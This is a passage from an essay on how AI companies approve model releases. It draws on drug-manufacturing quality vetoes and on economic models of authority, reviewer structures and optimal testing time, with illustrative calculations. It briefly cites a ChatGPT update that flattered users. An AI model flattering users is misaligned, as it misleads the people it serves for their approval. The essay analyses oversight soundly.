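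If a batch of tablets contains slightly too little of the active ingredient, the head of production may think that patients wouldn't notice and that a shortage would hurt them more. Under the rules, the quality unit must still reject the batch if it fails its specification, and the head of production would break the law by shipping it anyway. The company may be allowed to reprocess the batch.

The quality unit's veto works partly because outsiders can check how the unit uses it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories and their records, and it can treat a drug as illegal to sell because of how the company made it, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the tablets. A company still hires and pays its own quality staff, and the FDA regularly criticises manufacturers whose quality units failed to do their job. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that quality staff will stand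 up to their employer, but those who do can cite it.

### What carries over to AI models

AI companies could use ordinary error budgets for outages, since chatbots are online services. A budget for bad behaviour is harder because somebody has to count the failures. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and the company tolerates one serious failure in 10,000, or 1,000 a month. If its monitoring software detects only half of them, releases will continue until about 2,000 failures have occurred. If the software also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, false alarms alone will use up almost the whole budget. People would have to check the flags, and the company would need to know how many failures the software misses.

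Users also don't recognize some failures. *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products* (2024) recommends watching users' feedback after a launch, especially negative or confused reactions. This is sensible advice for a chatbot that misunderstands questions, but it would have worked less well for one that flattered users, because many of them liked the flattery.

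An error budget also permits some harm before it stops releases. That is acceptable when the harm is a few minutes of downtime. Few executives would want to write down how many dangerous answers to suicidal users they will tolerate each month, though a company that releases a chatbot capable of giving them accepts some number even if it never states one. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, one failure may be too many, and freezing the next release would come too late.

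The drug rules deal with that problem by requiring approval first, but the quality unit has an easier question than software testers do. By the time it examines a batch, the company has tested the drug on patients and the FDA has usually approved it, so the unit checks whether the batch matches a design that others have already judged safe enough. A software company can copy a model perfectly, so it hardly needs anyone to compare the copies. Its testers have to judge the design itself, which is closer to approving a new drug.

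People who test AI models also have no complete specification to test against. A chemist can measure how much of an ingredient a tablet contains and compare the result with a permitted range, but two careful readers of OpenAI's Model Spec may disagree about whether a reply is warm or flattering. A veto based on such judgements would give testers more personal discretion than a drug company's quality unit has. Bolton's objection to making testers certify a product is therefore stronger for AI models than for most software.

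It also matters whether the company can undo a mistake. It can withdraw a hosted model but not an open-weight one. Repairing even a hosted model is less precise than correcting a line of code, because training it further to fix one fault can change behaviour that testers have already checked. The table matches some kinds of fault with the arrangement that seems to suit each best.

| Fault | Can staff define it in advance? | Can the company undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
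| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outages | Yes | Yes | Error budget |
| Frequent minor errors in a hosted model | Mostly | Usually | Error budget, with people checking a sample |
| Harmful replies to vulnerable users | Partly | The model can be withdrawn, but the harm may be lasting | Approval before launch, then close monitoring |
| Dangerous abilities in an open-weight model | Partly | No | Approval by someone outside the product team |
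| A tester's sense that something is wrong | No | Depends on the fault | Investigation before launch |

Two of the drug rules would transfer with little change. The quality unit approves the batch that the company will sell and can't rely on results from a different batch. A reviewer with the same power at an AI company could refuse to approve a model tested only at an earlier checkpoint until staff had repeated the important tests on the final version. The reviewer wouldn't have to show that the two versions behaved differently.

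Drug companies must also look for the cause of any unexplained discrepancy, so a quality reviewer who finds an odd result in a batch record doesn't have to prove that the tablets are dangerous. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to investigate its testers' doubts about the April 2025 update before releasing it.

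## Economic models of approval and release timing

Economists and engineers have modelled some of the problems that testers describe, such as what happens when a superior can overrule an expert, or when every day of testing costs money. Three of their models, published between 1980 and 1997, help explain patterns in the evidence on AI companies. This section applies them to AI releases only as an illustration. The models were developed to study organisations in general or ordinary software, the numbers below are invented, and nobody seems to have fitted any of the three to real decisions about launching an AI model.

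### Executives with their own evidence

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that people with the formal right to decide often leave the decision to a subordinate because they know little about the options. A superior in that position does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, as long as both want roughly similar things. If the superior does know the options, they pick the one they prefer, whatever the subordinate recommends.

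Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns what the options are worth, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate's choice prevails only if the subordinate knows and the superior doesn't, which has probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose a team of testers has *e* = 0.6 and the executives above them have *E* = 0.3. The testers' choice prevails with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the company then gives its executives a dashboard of user data that raises *E* to 0.8, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The testers' choice now prevails less than a third as often, although they know as much as before and the written rules have not changed.

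Something like this may have happened before the April 2025 ChatGPT update, when managers had trial results to weigh against the testers' doubts. The model assumes, however, that an informed superior sees the true value of each option, and those results did not show the harm that flattery could do. *E* is better read here as the chance that managers think they know enough. Misleading data reduces testers' influence as much as good data does, but it leads the company to a worse decision.

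The dashboard can also make testers work less hard. Let *b* be the subordinate's benefit when their own choice prevails, and *βb* their average benefit when the superior's favourite does, where *β* is at most 1. If learning about the options costs the subordinate *g*(*e*) in effort, their expected payoff is

*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*).

The subordinate benefits from effort only through the middle term, which shrinks as *E* grows. The subordinate adds effort until the cost of a little more equals its benefit, at (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*). If effort costs *ce*²/2, where *c* is a constant, then *e* = (1 − *E*)*b*/*c*. If *e* = 0.6 when *E* = 0.3, *b*/*c* is about 0.86. When *E* rises to 0.8, *e* drops to about 0.17, and the testers' choice prevails about 3% of the time, instead of the 12% expected if *e* had stayed at 0.6.

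This gives an argument for a veto that does not require testers to be wiser than executives. If the testers held the formal right to decide, their choice would stand even when the executives were informed, and they would work until (1 − *βE*)*b* = *g*′(*e*). With *β* = 0.5 and *E* still at 0.8, *e* would be about 0.51, three times as high as without the right. But executives would have to accept some choices they knew they disliked, which Aghion and Tirole call a loss of control. The effect may be smaller in practice, because many testers, like those in the German car-software team, care about the work whether or not their view prevails.

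In the model, subordinates who distrust their superiors also have a reason to withhold early findings. If sharing a finding helps the superior investigate, the subordinate gains from sharing it only when *β* is greater than *e*. A tester with *e* = 0.6 would therefore want executives to be better informed only if the executives' favourite option gave the tester, on average, more than 60% of the benefit of the tester's own choice.

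Aghion and Tirole found that urgency makes a superior more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory look, which increases the subordinate's real authority. Their model has one subordinate, but an AI company has at least two groups with different aims. The proposal in front of the executives is usually to launch, so urgency helps the product team that made it. This is consistent with the complaints that a tight schedule weakened GPT-4o's testers. *E* and *e* are hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting how often superiors overrule subordinates is not an adequate measure, because subordinates who expect to be overruled don't make the proposal.

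*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that advise managers. It argues that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. An executive who reads only an automated summary of test results would be in the same position as those managers.

### How many reviewers must agree

A company can also change its decisions by rearranging its reviewers. People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation's structure affects how these errors combine. A project needs every reviewer's approval in what they call a hierarchy, but only one approval in a polyarchy.

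Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gave a formula that covers the cases in between. If each of *n* reviewers independently approves a project with probability *p*, and the project needs at least *k* approvals, it passes with probability

Σ [*n*!/(*j*!(*n* − *j*)!)] *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*.

Suppose three reviewers each independently approve a bad model with probability 0.3. If all three must approve, the model passes with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If one approval is enough, it passes unless all three reject it, so the probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

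| Approvals needed | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| One of three | 99.9% | 65.7% |

The best rule depends on how many models are good and how much a bad release costs. Suppose 80 models in 100 are good, each good release is worth 1 unit, and each bad one costs *L*. Requiring all three approvals yields 58.3 − 0.54*L*, and requiring two yields 77.8 − 4.32*L*. Unanimity is better once a bad release costs more than about five times what a good one brings in. Above 108 times, even unanimity loses money, and the company should release nothing until its reviewers improve.

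These calculations help explain why careful people in the same company can disagree about vetoes. A product manager who expects a bad release to cause a week of embarrassment will prefer a lenient approval rule, while a researcher who worries about weapons will want approval to be unanimous.

The figures also depend on every reviewer examining every model. Under many real arrangements, a launch goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so a reviewer who doesn't examine a model in effect approves it. If each reviewer independently fails to examine half of the launches, the chance that a given reviewer lets a bad model through rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and all three let it through 0.65³ = 27% of the time. That is ten times the rate under compulsory review, even though the reviewers are equally skilled and have the same right to refuse. OpenAI's board committee could have this problem.

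Reviewers may also be less strict when others will check after them. In the earlier working-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let reviewers choose their own standards and found that those in a hierarchy chose lower ones than those in a polyarchy. If each of the three reviewers became more lenient and passed half of the bad models, 12.5% would get through a unanimous review instead of 2.7%.

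### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The greatest weakness of the example is its assumption that reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 20% of bad models have a fault that none of the three can see, and that each reviewer passes the remaining bad models with probability 0.125. Each still passes 30% of bad models overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so nobody's individual record looks any worse. But the share that passes a unanimous review is now

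0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%.

Requiring all three approvals does almost nothing to catch the hidden fault. If the reviewers shared every mistake, 30% of bad models would pass under any of the approval rules, and one reviewer would work as well as three.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared mistakes among 28 language models that voted on whether to approve items in four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. Among open-weight models from different families, the underlying errors had an average correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If every judge is right 80% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, their formula gives a majority vote of unlimited size an error rate of about 14%, compared with 20% for one judge. Asking the same model three times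 and taking the majority answer gave almost no improvement.

These results bear directly on companies that use language models to grade other models, and less directly on human reviewers. Human reviewers can still share training and assumptions, though, or rely on the same test report. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for panels that average their scores. If the members' biases have correlation *ρ*, a panel of *k* people removes bias about as well as

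*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent people. Twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors still largely cancel out, so the panel's score looks much more reliable than one person's while containing nearly the same bias. The results that favoured the April 2025 ChatGPT update had a shared weakness of this kind.

A company gains more from a reviewer whose mistakes differ from those of its existing reviewers than from one who shares their background. Anthropic has a separate team criticise a report on dangerous abilities, which may help for this reason, though the critics still start from the report.

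Sah and Stiglitz's model is hard to test on AI releases. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) reports that a researcher tested the model's predictions on mutual fund data. An investor can usually look up how a rejected share performed afterwards, but a company that holds back an AI model rarely learns whether it would have been harmless, so nobody can calculate how often the company's reviewers wrongly reject good models.

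### When to stop testing

Okumoto and Goel published a formula in 1980 for the best day to release software. It balances the cost of another day's testing against the cost of faults that customers would otherwise find. The table defines the symbols, following Awasthi and Chaudhary's *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), and gives example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
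| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Faults that would eventually appear | 200 |
| *b* | Rate at which testers detect each remaining fault | 0.05 a day |
| *c*1 | Cost of fixing a fault during testing | $1,000 |
| *c*2 | Cost of fixing a fault after release | $5,000 |
| *c*3 | Cost of a day's testing, including delay | $10,000 |
| *T* | Day of release | To be found |
| *L* | Length of the product's life | Much longer than *T* |

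Let *m*(*t*) be the number of faults that people expect to have found by day *t*. Testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number left, so d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* − *m*). Starting from zero, this gives

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)).

The total cost of releasing on day *T* is

*C*(*T*) = *c*1*m*(*T*) + *c*2[*m*(*L*) − *m*(*T*)] + *c*3*T*.

Another day's testing costs *c*3. It finds about *ab*e^(−*bT*) faults, each of which is cheaper to fix now than later by *c*2 − *c*1. The company should stop when the saving no longer covers the cost, that is, when *ab*e^(−*bT*)(*c*2 − *c*1) = *c*3. Solving for *T* gives the formula, as Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, restate it:

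*T** = (1/*b*) ln[*ab*(*c*2 − *c*1)/*c*3].

Here *c*2 − *c*1 is $4,000 and *c*3 is $10,000 a day, so *T** = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 days. Testers begin by finding 10 faults a day. By day 28 they have found 150 of the 200 faults and are finding 2.5 a day, which saves $10,000, the same amount that a day of testing costs. If *c*2 − *c*1 doubles to $8,000, *T** becomes 20 × ln 8, or about 42 days, and 25 faults remain at release instead of 50.

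Whoever decides which harms count in *c*2 therefore influences the release date. Staff who agree on every test result may still disagree about this. An engineer might include only the cost of the repair, while a trust and safety specialist would add the harm to users and a lawyer the risk of a lawsuit. If the company counted fewer harms and *c*2 − *c*1 fell from 4 to 1, the formula would give a testing time of 20 × ln 1 = 0.

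The other inputs are disputable too. Staff don't know how many faults there are until they have looked, and *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) offers a stopping rule for when the number is unknown. A manager who believed there were 100 faults instead of 200 would stop after 14 days. The formula also treats all faults as equally costly and equally easy to find, and it assumes that fixing one doesn't create another, although retraining an AI model can easily create new faults.

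Nagaraju and Fiondella found that, even for ordinary software, most such formulas were "either unused or untested". They tried this one on a published record of 397 faults, using illustrative costs. A company that released as soon as the formula indicated would have spent about 21% more than the lowest possible cost. Waiting until the formula had given the same result at about 40 further checks would have reduced the excess to below 1%, but a manager could not have known in advance how long to wait. The formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for setting a release date.

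### Competition, careers and permanent harm

All three models leave out competition between companies. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* describes how software companies release early to stay competitive and patch faults later. Awasthi and Chaudhary note that *c*3 can include delay costs, but the formula treats *c*3 as fixed when it partly depends on what rivals do. If two companies each feared that the other would launch first, and each doubled its *c*3 to 20, both would test for 14 days instead of 28 and neither would gain a lead.

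Competition also weakens strict review. Sah and Stiglitz treated a market as a polyarchy, because one firm may accept an idea that another rejects. If five developers could each build the same dangerous model, and each required three independent approvals, the chance that at least one would release it is 1 − 0.973⁵, or about 13%, compared with 2.7% for a single developer.

These models also largely leave out careers. Sah and Stiglitz deliberately set rewards and punishments aside, so their reviewers lose nothing by saying no. Aghion and Tirole do include pay. In their model, a subordinate with a large enough share of the profit always recommends what the superior would have chosen, so the superior has less reason to check. A tester with valuable equity might therefore gain influence because they no longer disagree with their superior. The model does not cover a tester who sees the danger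 but stays silent because they expect to lose their job for reporting it.

These models fit worst when a company cannot undo the harm. Aghion and Tirole considered a superior who lets a project start and can stop it later at a cost. The superior stops it only if continuing would cause a larger loss. This fairly describes withdrawing a chatbot update, but it doesn't apply to an open-weight model, which the company can't withdraw. The release formula likewise assumes that money can repair any fault. If *c*2 − *c*1 were 1,000 times as large as in the first example, the formula would extend testing from 28 days to about 166, with roughly a one in 20 chance that a fault remained. A company might accept those odds for a fault that was expensive to repair, but hardly for one that could help someone start an epidemic.
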